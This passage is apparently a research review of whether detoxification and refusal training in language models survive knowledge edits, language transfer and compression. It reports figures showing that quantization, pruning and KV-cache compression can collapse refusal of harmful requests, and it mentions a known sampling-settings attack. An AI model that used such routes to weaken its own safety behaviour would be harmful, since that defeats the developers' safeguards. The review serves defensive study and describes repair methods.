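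**Edits to shared layers may interfere with each other.** MEMIT changes the second feed-forward matrix in several layers, which holds the value vectors. Lee and colleagues attribute the offset that keeps GPT-2 from activating its toxic neurons to value vectors in earlier layers, so a factual edit there could weaken it. A single fact probably wouldn't do much harm, especially if Yang and colleagues are right that the effect is spread across the network. The risk is greater when the detoxification is a localized edit, as in DINM and the work of Das and colleagues. The results from Das and colleagues suggest that edits in many different layers can reduce toxicity. If so, a developer could detoxify a model without changing the layers reserved for factual edits, though the model's text might become less coherent.

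**Steering vectors may fit an updated model poorly.** Like PPLM's classifier, a steering vector matches the activations of one model. Suppose an update rotates the toxic direction until its cosine similarity with the old vector is 0.5. Subtracting a vector of length 1 then removes only 0.5 along the new toxic direction, which weakens detoxification, and adds an unwanted push of 0.87 at right angles to it. Similarities this low are common between different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so steering the wrong layer after pruning could cause such a mismatch. Quantization or a single factual edit would probably rotate the direction much less.

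Goyal and colleagues came closest to testing the last prediction, and their result is reassuring. They used autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to steer the instruction-tuned version, which had gone through a further round of training, and the steering still reduced toxicity. Old vectors that stop working can be replaced quickly. CausalDetox takes about one hour on a graphics processor to collect new activations and a few seconds to rank the heads again.

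## Stress tests: broken text, accumulated edits and other languages

A later update can undo an edit's detoxification only if the edit worked. Dong, Tang and colleagues tested how reliably knowledge editing detoxifies six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They compared two methods, DINM and FT-M. DINM searches for a toxic layer, then tunes a single matrix on one attack and its safe answer. FT-M also fine-tunes part of the model on attacks paired with safe answers, but skips the search. The study's tests, like the original DINM tests, measure whether answers are safe rather than politely worded.

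### Safe scores from broken text

Many answers that counted as safe were broken text rather than refusals. When a user asks how to hack a cash machine, an edited model may reply "Car. Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels this reply safe because it contains nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call such cases pseudo-detoxification.

They wrote a simple detector to find them. It splits each answer into tokens and flags it if one token dominates, if repeated token sequences cover most of the answer, or if the answer ends in a loop of nearly identical tokens. The criteria are strict, so ordinary repetition should not be flagged.

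The first test used 50 attacks from SafeEdit and ran DINM for ten steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost only repeated text. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

This is a harsh test for Mistral, because Wang and colleagues, who developed DINM, used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LLaMA2 but one 50 times lower, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for Mistral. Dong and colleagues later tried five learning rates, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻³, with 1 to 15 editing steps. In most models, stronger editing meant fewer unsafe answers and more repetition. Low learning rates caused less damage but were too weak to detoxify Mistral properly.

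That last result is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect defence that Wang and colleagues reported for Mistral at the lowest of these rates. The two teams used different classifiers, which could explain part of the gap. If the retest left out DINM's added instruction, that could also explain part of it, because the instruction accounted for much of Mistral's original gain.

Qwen2-7B was again the exception, with no noticeable repetition under DINM. Its output did become repetitive under FT-M, so stability depends on the editing method as well as the model.

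There is other evidence that DINM can produce broken text. In one example from the original DINM paper, the edited Mistral model answers a question about selling stolen art by repeatedly stating that such sales are illegal. Wang and colleagues marked this as safe, which is defensible because the answer does at least decline the request. A repetition detector would probably treat it the same as "Car. Car. Car." Lu and colleagues found that DINM also damaged answers to harmless requests. Their fluency score, which falls when text repeats, dropped from 7.9 to 1.2 for LLaMA3 and from 7.7 to 3.4 for LLaMA2, but only from 7.4 to 6.7 for an instruction-tuned Mistral.

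Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Suppose a weak edit leaves 12 of 50 answers unsafe and 3 repetitive, while a strong edit leaves none unsafe and 41 repetitive. The strong edit scores higher on safety alone, with 100% of its answers safe compared with 76% for the weak edit. But it has 41 failures on the combined count, and the weak edit has 15.

Anyone testing a later update, including compression, should count both unsafe answers and repetitive ones before and after it, because a damaged model that repeats itself can appear detoxified. If an update stopped the repetition, unsafe answers could return and look like lost detoxification, even though the model had never learned to refuse.

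The combined count still misses some failures. The detector catches only extreme repetition, so it misses fluent nonsense. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect score, because all the test prompts were harmful. Qwen2's good results could therefore hide needless refusals like those DINM caused in LLaMA3.

### Ten edits in one model

Most tests of DINM restore the original model after each edit, but a developer who patches a model whenever a new attack appears would accumulate edits. Dong and colleagues imitated this by editing the same model on ten unsafe examples from SafeEdit, one after another, and testing all ten attacks after each edit. If the edits were compatible, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

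They had already chosen the learning rate and number of steps for each model by the combined failure count.

| Model | Learning rate | Steps per edit | Result as DINM edits accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama3-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | Severe repetition |
| Mistral-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | Severe repetition |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 | Severe repetition |
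| Ministral-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | More unsafe answers, without repetition |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 | Worse after more than eight edits |

One likely cause is that the edits overlap. In the original DINM tests, the method chose the last layer of Mistral for all 1,350 test cases and the 29th layer of LLaMA2 for 85% of them. Ten edits in a row would therefore mostly change the same matrix. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA2 performed well after repeated edits.

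The total amount of training also grew, from at most 15 steps in the earlier tests to 130 (ten edits of 13 steps each). The earlier tests had already shown that more steps cause more repetition. Training for 130 steps on a single example would be a useful control. If that broke the model just as badly, conflict between the examples would not be the cause. Ministral's result looks more like real interference, since its unsafe answers increased without any repetition.

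Dong and colleagues tested only one random order of edits. They argue that one failure is enough, because a robust method should not depend on a lucky order. This is reasonable for the five models that failed, but Llama2's success might not hold in another order. With only ten prompts, one failure is also consistent with a true failure rate from about 2% to 40%. If the first example triggers repetition by itself, accumulation is not the cause.

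The ten edits in this experiment all aim to detoxify the model, and they partly duplicate each other. Wang and colleagues found that a single DINM edit for one category of harm protected LLaMA2 against more than 70% of attacks in other categories, and Mistral against more than 95%. Later edits may therefore add damage with little new benefit. A factual update has a different aim and may change different layers, so we can't predict from these results how much damage it would do.

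Other editing methods may handle accumulated edits better. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case study in which later safety edits did not undermine earlier ones. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) puts the practical limit for editing methods in general at a few dozen edits.

### Edits in English, attacks in other languages

Dong and colleagues used 100 attacks in their third test: 60 from SafeEdit and 40 from LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the attacks into Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese, and also judged whether the answers were safe.

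DINM and FT-M often failed even when the edit and the test were in the same language. Only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently across all nine languages. DINM was much less effective on other models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made Ministral less safe.

The English results also differed from those in the first test, which the team takes as further evidence that the methods are fragile. But some difference was to be expected, because the team had picked the best of 75 combinations of learning rate and number of steps using only 50 prompts, and part of that combination's advantage was probably luck.

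Edits made in English mostly failed to protect the models in the other eight languages. DINM on Qwen2 was again the main exception. Dong and colleagues see little evidence that FT-M edits transfer at all, but their counts for Qwen2 suggest otherwise. The table shows unsafe answers out of 100, excluding repetition.

| Method | Language of edit | Language of test | Before (Gemini) | After (Gemini) | After (human raters) |
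|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 84 | 7 | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 84 | 31 | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 82 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 | 41 | 41 |

FT-M edits in English cut the number of unsafe Chinese answers from 86 to 41, and worked far better than FT-M edits in Chinese. Some of this drop may reflect broken text rather than safer answers, since FT-M can make Qwen2 repeat itself, but the drop is large enough that it still needs an explanation.

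The two human raters agreed with Gemini on 95% to 98% of answers. However, they checked only Qwen2's answers in English and Chinese, and the team chose Qwen2 because it produced the least broken text. Gemini's accuracy on broken text from the other models, or on answers in Bengali, is unknown. Gemini was also the translator, so a phrase it misunderstands could distort both the prompt and the verdict.

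### Why preference training transfers better

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reports much better transfer for attempts to reduce toxic wording. The researchers trained several models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then sampled 25 continuations of each provocative prompt in 17 languages. Averaged over the languages, toxicity probability fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama3-8B.

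Repetition probably doesn't explain the result for mGPT, because its proportion of distinct word pairs barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.81. However, its perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7. In Aya-23, another multilingual model, the proportion of distinct word pairs fell further, from 0.78 to 0.66.

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked for neurons in mGPT that promote toxic words. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that did this and were active on provocative English prompts. Many of these were also active on such prompts in other languages, and some promoted words on the same theme in several languages. Turning down all 36 lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After English DPO, the neurons were less active in every language.

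The effect was weaker in languages that mGPT represents less like English. The team measured this similarity by how accurately the model's activations matched sentences with their English translations. This accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The shared neurons may be only part of the mechanism, since the most toxic neurons explained only a minority of DPO's effect in the models that Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied.

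Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which training a model to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly between languages. But Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found that refusals can transfer too. They used DPO on 2,889 English examples to train two Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled. Across 12 European languages, the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. These results weaken the simple explanation that DINM and FT-M failed because insults share neurons across languages and refusals do not.

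Krasnodębska and colleagues still conclude that English training alone is not enough. In the larger model, 19.8% of attacks in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak still worked. The smaller model often answered in the wrong language, and the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A safety score alone would not reveal this fault or repetition.

The amount of training is a more plausible explanation. DPO used thousands of examples and changed weights throughout the network, while DINM used one example and changed one matrix. *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested something in between, ordinary fine-tuning on 300 non-toxic sentences in a single language. With so little data, the results depended heavily on the training language. Aya Expanse 8B's average toxicity score across seven test languages started at 23%. It fell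 by 10 percentage points after training in Spanish and 9 after German, but rose by 2 after English and 10 after Hindi.

The model matters too, since one DINM example in English was enough to protect Qwen2 in Chinese. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal transfers well between languages in some architectures and poorly in others. The refusal direction is the pattern of activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that a direction found in a language with good safety training works broadly, but one found in a language with very weak safety training does not. The evidence on the amount of training is mixed. Beniwal and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on only 10%, 20% or 30% of their sentences. They report that detoxification still transferred, especially between languages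 that the model represents in similar ways. This is some evidence against the amount of training as the explanation, but even their full data set is far smaller than those used for DPO. Running DPO on one example, or DINM on thousands, would be a more direct test.

Teaching a model a new language is a later update, and it may weaken earlier safety training. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and conclude that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. They cite 2025 work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning safety-trained models on new languages made them less safe, even when the training data were harmless. A developer who detoxifies a model in English and later adds Hausa should therefore test it again in both languages.

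## Measurements before and after compression

Developers usually check that a compressed model behaves as it did before by measuring perplexity or scores on a general exam such as MMLU. Several teams have also measured toxicity or refusal before and after compression. Toxicity mostly stayed level or fell, while refusal often weakened, sometimes drastically. Most of the models were base or chat models that nobody had deliberately detoxified, so only a few results bear directly on whether compression undoes detoxification.

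### How quantization rounds weights

Quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block that the software rounds together. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. Weights of 0.212 and 0.219 both round to 0.2 at 4 bits, but they stay distinct at 8 bits, where they round to 0.2125 and 0.21875.

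A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. If one weight were 8, the 4-bit step would be 1, and every weight smaller than 0.5 in magnitude would become zero. Rounding weights in small groups, each with its own step, can limit this problem.

Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors matter. GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are always equal, with weights of 0.24 and 0.33. Ordinary rounding to one decimal place gives 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.5 instead of 0.57. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.2, adds the missing 0.04 to the second to make 0.37, and rounds that to 0.4, which brings the total to 0.6, closer to the original.

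AWQ protects the weights that multiply the largest activations, because errors there affect the output most. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, 0.24 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.04. Doubling it first gives 0.48, which rounds to 0.5, and halving the input makes the effective weight 0.25, an error of 0.01. AWQ leaves activations at full precision, whereas SmoothQuant rounds both activations and weights.

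### How pruning ranks weights

Pruning methods differ mainly in how they choose which weights to set to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. For example, a weight of 0.5 with an input of 0.1 has a product of 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 with an input of 3 has a product of 0.3. Wanda would therefore remove the 0.5 weight, while magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight.

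GBLM's ranking includes gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error depends on each weight. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps, much as GPTQ does.

### Toxicity in pruned and quantized models

Xu, Gupta and colleagues compressed two families of models, Llama-2 and Tülu-2, in many different ways. Llama-2 is a base model, and Tülu-2 is a version of it that other developers had fine-tuned on about 326,000 instructions and answers. Each model continued 6,016 ToxiGen prompts about minority groups by adding the most likely next word at each step, and OpenAI's moderation service scored the results. The table gives the share of toxic continuations for the versions with 13 billion weights.

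| Compression | Llama-2-13B | Tülu-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.38% | 0.14% |
| 8-bit quantization | 7.44% | 0.15% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.69% | 0.17% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.32% | 0.10% |
| Magnitude pruning, 60% of weights | 3.31% | 0.39% |
| SparseGPT, 60% | 10.96% | 0.24% |
| Wanda, 60% | 11.17% | 0.47% |
| GBLM, 60% | 8.06% | 0.35% |

Magnitude pruning greatly reduced Llama-2's measured toxicity, but mostly because the outputs, as Xu, Gupta and colleagues put it, "are not even language". They say compression can lower toxicity by degrading what the model writes, but on these prompts only magnitude pruning did this. SparseGPT and Wanda also raised perplexity sharply once they removed half the weights, yet toxicity went up slightly, so damaged text doesn't always get a low toxicity score.

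The drop in toxicity of about two points after quantization is probably not meaningful. Removing the smallest 10% of weights, which should hardly change the model, lowered Llama-2's toxicity by almost as much, to 7.67%. When text is generated by always picking the most likely word, a small change to the weights can change one word and then everything after it. Xu, Gupta and colleagues reasonably conclude that quantization mostly preserves toxicity.

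The Tülu-2 results come close to a test of detoxification followed by compression. Fine-tuning had cut toxic continuations from 9.38% to 0.14%. After 4-bit GPTQ, the rate was 0.10%, compared with 7.32% for the quantized base model, Llama-2, so quantization preserved nearly all of the benefit. Pruning with Wanda more than tripled Tülu-2's toxic continuations, but only from roughly 8 to 28, and the pruned Tülu-2 was still 96% less toxic than the pruned Llama-2.

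However, Tülu-2 was trained to be an assistant, and lower toxicity was only one effect of that training. Tülu-2 also received each prompt as a message from a user, while Llama-2 received it as text to continue. Some of Tülu-2's advantage may come from this format, which compression can't remove.

Bias changed differently from toxicity. On BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, bias stayed level or grew as pruning removed more weights, except with magnitude pruning. Quantization left the overall score about the same but changed the scores for particular groups. In Llama-2-13B, 8-bit quantization raised the bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2 points.

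Llama-2 predicts African-American English less well than standard English, and compression raised perplexity on both without narrowing the gap. Even with half its weights removed, the model predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African-American English. Some detoxification methods also raise perplexity on text related to minority groups, so detoxifying a model and then compressing it could worsen its predictions of such text at both steps.

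### Toxic writing on request

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, report much larger drops in toxicity, but from a different kind of test. They prompted newer chat models to continue the openings of Wikipedia articles with toxic text. Another language model then removed refusals, empty replies and replies that ignored the instruction. The toxicity columns in the table show the percentage of remaining continuations that scored 0.5 or more on Toxic-BERT, the open classifier behind Detoxify.

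| Quantization | Llama-3.1-8B, toxic | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B, toxic | Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 79.7% |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 88.2% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 79.9% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 76.6% | 64.8% | 50.4% | 78.7% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 52.4% | 42.6% | 19.4% | 74.6% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0% | 58.5% | 25.6% | 79.2% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 24.8% | 47.5% | 24.7% | 75.1% |

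Stronger quantization generally meant fewer toxic continuations. One possible reason is length, since a longer text has more room for an insult and some quantized models wrote less. Llama's average toxic continuation shrank from 220 tokens to 81 under SmoothQuant. To test this, Marcuzzi and colleagues limited the unquantized Llama and Qwen models to 50, 100 or 150 tokens. The unquantized models were still more toxic than quantized versions that wrote texts of similar length. Qwen's texts also grew from 130 tokens to 148 under SmoothQuant, but its toxicity still fell by more than half.

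Length is therefore not the main cause of the drop in toxicity. Marcuzzi and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the models' internal representations, but ruling out length doesn't establish this. Writing toxic text on request also requires following instructions, and quantization weakened that ability. The Llama versions with the largest drops in toxicity also lost 16 to 21 points on MMLU, and SmoothQuant reduced the share of replies that followed the prompt. Weaker instruction following doesn't explain every case, because GPTQ more than halved Qwen's toxicity while lowering its MMLU score by only half a point.

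These figures give little information about how often a detoxified model writes toxic text without being asked to, which is more relevant. The difference in instructions is also a plausible reason why Xu, Gupta and colleagues found almost no effect from quantization.

Stereotyping rose slightly in the models' written answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues used BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer, and scored each model by the share of answers that followed a stereotype minus the share that went against one. Llama's score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and to 13.0 with 3-bit, while Qwen's stayed near 2. In another test, an attendant reminds a driver about something, and the text refers to the driver as "her". A 3-bit reasoning model took "her" to mean the attendant because it assumed the attendant was the woman.

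A measure based on probabilities seemed to show the opposite. It is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the matching sentence without the stereotype, so a balanced model scores 50%. With 3-bit AWQ, Llama's score fell from 73% to 67%, closer to balance. But the quantized models had become less confident about both kinds of sentence, so Marcuzzi and colleagues interpreted the change as greater uncertainty rather than less bias.

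### Refusal in quantized models

Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that quantization can make a model revert to unsafe answers even when its perplexity, an ordinary measure of quality, stays low, according to the summary in Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two chat models complied with harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% before compression and, in the paper's main table, 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. This comparison is misleading because the AWQ test also changed the sampling settings, which is itself a known attack. Under those settings, the unquantized model apparently complied with 29.8%, so AWQ added about 13 percentage points. Gemma-7B-Instruct went from 9.4% to 17.9% in the same test.

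The other three methods in that study fine-tune the model as part of quantization. With ten harmless training examples, Llama-2 complied with 17% to 42% of harmful requests at 4 bits. With ten openly harmful examples, it complied with 71% to 85%. These results combine the effect of rounding with that of fine-tuning, which can weaken safety training on its own, but a developer who uses such a method gets both effects. General quality scores changed far less than safety did.

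Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer can skip the safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The study covers six models and 45 quantized versions of them. It measures text quality by BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference text. In ten versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady, fell slightly or improved. The table shows five of these ten versions.

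| Model | Method | Change in text quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The number of bits alone does not explain these losses. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, all at 4 bits, lost much of their refusal while keeping their quality. A common 4-bit version in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, changed refusal by at most 2.7 points across the six models. The largest losses were in small models, and none of the six had more than about 7 billion weights, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

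A language model labeled each reply, and a stronger one rechecked 11,470 labels. Their labels matched in about 90% of cases, and the recheck did not overturn any of the dangerous cases it covered. But both models had to label every reply as either refusal or compliance, so some of the lost refusals could be confused text that would not help anyone do harm.

Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside the models. The refusal direction in their activations hardly moved, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version tested. Neurons that respond strongly to harmful requests took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of versions that kept refusing. The wording of refusals was a better guide, since models that refused much less often also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways and made them longer. A score based on such changes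 flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the 45. Kadadekar chose the score's settings on the same models, so it would need recalibrating before use on others.

### Compressing the attention memory

Refusal can fail even if the weights stay the same. As a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so software often keeps it at low precision.

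Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the KV cache in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They measured the share of harmful requests each model had originally refused but answered after compression. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits and answered 90.3% of them at 4 bits. Mistral-7B answered 15.2% at 4 bits, although its perplexity had risen by only 3%. Llama-3.1 did not begin to fail until 2 bits, when it answered 58.1%. Gemma-2-9B answered 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

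No single setting was safe for every model. Larger models were not always safer, as Qwen-2.5-72B also collapsed at 2 bits. In a standard production setup that stored the cache in one 8-bit number format, the smaller Qwen model lost 30.3% of its refusals.

They argue that this happens because refusal depends on a few directions in the activations, while perplexity reflects all of them. For example, if 4-bit rounding divides a layer's range into 15 steps and one unusually large component has a range of 30, each step is 2 wide. A component with a range of 1.5 fits inside a single step and loses nearly all its information. If refusal depends on that component, refusal disappears even though most of the network's output changes little.

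At 2 bits, models also began to refuse harmless prompts. A Yi model with 9 billion weights refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. The model had evidently lost much of its ability to tell harmless prompts from unsafe ones.

### How toxicity can fall while refusal weakens

These results are compatible because toxicity tests measure how toxic a model's wording is, while refusal tests measure whether it complies with harmful requests. If quantization weakens both a model's refusals and its ability to write vivid abuse, its refusal scores get worse and its toxicity scores improve.

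The choice of which replies to count can have the same effect. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for toxic text. Before quantization, it refuses 60 and writes 20 toxic texts among its 40 answers. Afterwards, it refuses 30 and writes 21 toxic texts among its 70 answers. The share of answers that are toxic falls from 50% to 30%, even though the model refuses half as often and writes one more toxic text. Marcuzzi and colleagues removed refusals before scoring, so their toxicity figures can't show whether models refused less often after quantization.

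### Does rounding erase small changes?

The best-known argument that compression could undo detoxification comes from research on unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books and then quantized them. With unlearning methods designed to also preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

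Zhang and colleagues explain this by rounding. These unlearning methods change each weight very little, to avoid harming the model. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.212 to 0.219 and the quantization step is 0.1, both values round to 0.2 and the change is lost. A quantized model that has unlearned the books would then be almost identical to one that never unlearned them. They conclude that a weight has to change by more than one step for quantization to preserve the difference.

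That condition is too strict. A weight that moves from 0.249 to 0.256 changes by the same 0.007 but crosses the boundary at 0.25, so its rounded value jumps from 0.2 to 0.3. For weights spread evenly within a step of size Δ, a small change δ crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ, and each crossing moves the rounded weight by Δ. The average change after rounding is

(δ/Δ) × Δ + (1 − δ/Δ) × 0 = δ,

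which is exactly the original change. In the example, 7 weights in 100 jump by 0.1 and the other 93 do not move, an average of 0.007.

Rounding adds noise to each weight's change, with a standard deviation of √(δ(Δ − δ)), or about 0.026 here, more than three times the change itself. Over many weights, though, the noise partly cancels. If a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1 and training raised every weight by 0.007, its output rises by about 29 with or without rounding, and the noise in that total is only about 1.6. A change that many weights share should therefore survive rounding. A change confined to a few weights, or one that depends on a precise balance between weights, could be lost in the noise.

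In the experiments, quantization seems to cancel the unlearning rather than just add random noise to the model. One unlearning method had lowered a model's score from 55.2 to 23.1 on news it was supposed to remember. After 4-bit quantization, the score rose to 45.8, close to the 48.2 of a quantized model that had never unlearned anything. Random noise would be unlikely to repair that damage.

An uneven spread of weights could reconcile the two. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a block whose largest weight is 200, which gives a 4-bit step of 25 and turns everything between −12.5 and 12.5 into zero. If most weights in such a block lie between −5 and 5, none of those is near a boundary, and small changes to them vanish. Counting how many rounded weights differ between the two quantized models would show how much of the unlearning was lost to rounding.

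Among detoxification methods, the argument matters most for those such as DPO, which makes many small adjustments to the weights. The calculation suggests that 4-bit quantization can preserve these adjustments where the weights are evenly spread, but could erase them where a few weights are very large. This is not a reason to expect that quantization always restores toxicity.

The closest experiment supports the more optimistic view. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 extra steps of safety training, then quantized both the retrained model and the original. The table shows how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test set succeeded.

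| Model | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After extra safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |

Quantization made both models less safe, but it did not delete the extra training. That training lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 4 percentage points at full precision and by 12 with 4-bit weights. If rounding had deleted it, the two quantized models would have had about the same success rate. The original model's own safety training was more fragile, since quantizing the weights roughly doubled that model's success rate.

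This experiment measured harmful compliance rather than toxic wording. Different training could leave smaller or less evenly spread changes. None of the studies above deliberately reduced the toxicity of a model's wording, quantized the model and compared it with a quantized copy of the original model. That comparison would need little more than an existing detoxified model, the original model and a standard set of prompts.

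### Protecting or restoring safety

A developer can prepare for quantization during safety training. Liu and colleagues add a few steps of a method that nudges all the weights by a random pattern v, first in one direction and then in the other, and compares the loss f on safety examples:

estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v.

Here θ stands for the weights and β for the size of the nudge. The method evaluates the model with slightly nudged weights, so it favours weights that stay safe after small errors, including rounding errors. With 4-bit weights, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. A version that changed only the most sensitive layers left this figure at 9.0%, though it improved two other safety measures. The extra steps took about two and a half minutes, after 19 minutes of ordinary safety training.

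Wee and colleagues instead change what quantization tries to preserve. Ordinary methods keep the quantized model's output as close as possible to the original's. Their method also pushes it away from the base model, which had no safety training. It minimises

L = KL(chat model, quantized model) − α × KL(base model, quantized model),

where KL is the same distance between word probabilities as in DINM and α is 0.75. The first term uses the 500 words that the chat model considers most likely, and the second uses the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The idea resembles DExperts, which also works with the difference between a safer model and a less safe one, but here the comparison happens once, during compression, and doesn't slow the finished model.

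A new quantization method was tested with 4-bit weights and activations on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety judgement. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% before quantization, 57.5% after the best existing method and 60.1% after the new one, which recovered roughly half of the loss. For Qwen2-7B, the new method recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost. Choosing a safe answer from a list differs from refusing a harmful request, so the effect on refusal could be larger or smaller.

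Q-resafe repairs a model's safety after quantization. It uses the original model to help build a set of safety examples, then trains the quantized model on them with DPO, a form of preference training. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to protect the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues report that it restores safety to about its level before quantization. Wee and colleagues object that the repair needs extra data and leaves some weights at higher precision, which reduces the memory savings. *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization itself to restore safety.

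The right repair for a compressed attention memory depends on which components the model relies on to refuse. If it relies on small components that share a rounding step with very large ones, giving small groups of components their own steps restores most of the refusal behavior. If it relies on the large components themselves, finer steps don't help, and the software has to keep the most important layers at 16 bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou find the most sensitive layer, then use 20 test prompts to tell which case applies. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

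These teams all measured refusal or safety judgement, so it is unclear how well their methods would protect against toxic wording. Wee and colleagues' method looks easiest to adapt. A developer could replace the base model with the model from before detoxification, so that quantization would push the compressed model away from the toxic version.

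## Measurements before and after factual updates

A factual edit changes far fewer weights than compression does, so it should disturb detoxification less, and a handful of edits did cause little measurable harm. But long series of edits severely damaged some models, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text brought back much of the toxicity that developers had removed. Researchers have also studied the reverse, whether making a model safer reduces its knowledge, though they define knowledge in several ways.

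### How a factual editor works

Meng and colleagues published ROME, a widely used factual editor, in 2022. It treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. A key k is the list of all the neurons' outputs for a given text, whereas Lee and colleagues use "key" for the weights of a single neuron. The matrix turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which later layers use to predict the next word.

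Suppose a model completes "Tim Cook is the CEO of" with "Google", and a developer wants "Apple". ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on several texts that mention Tim Cook and averages the keys at the last token of the name. The result is k\*.
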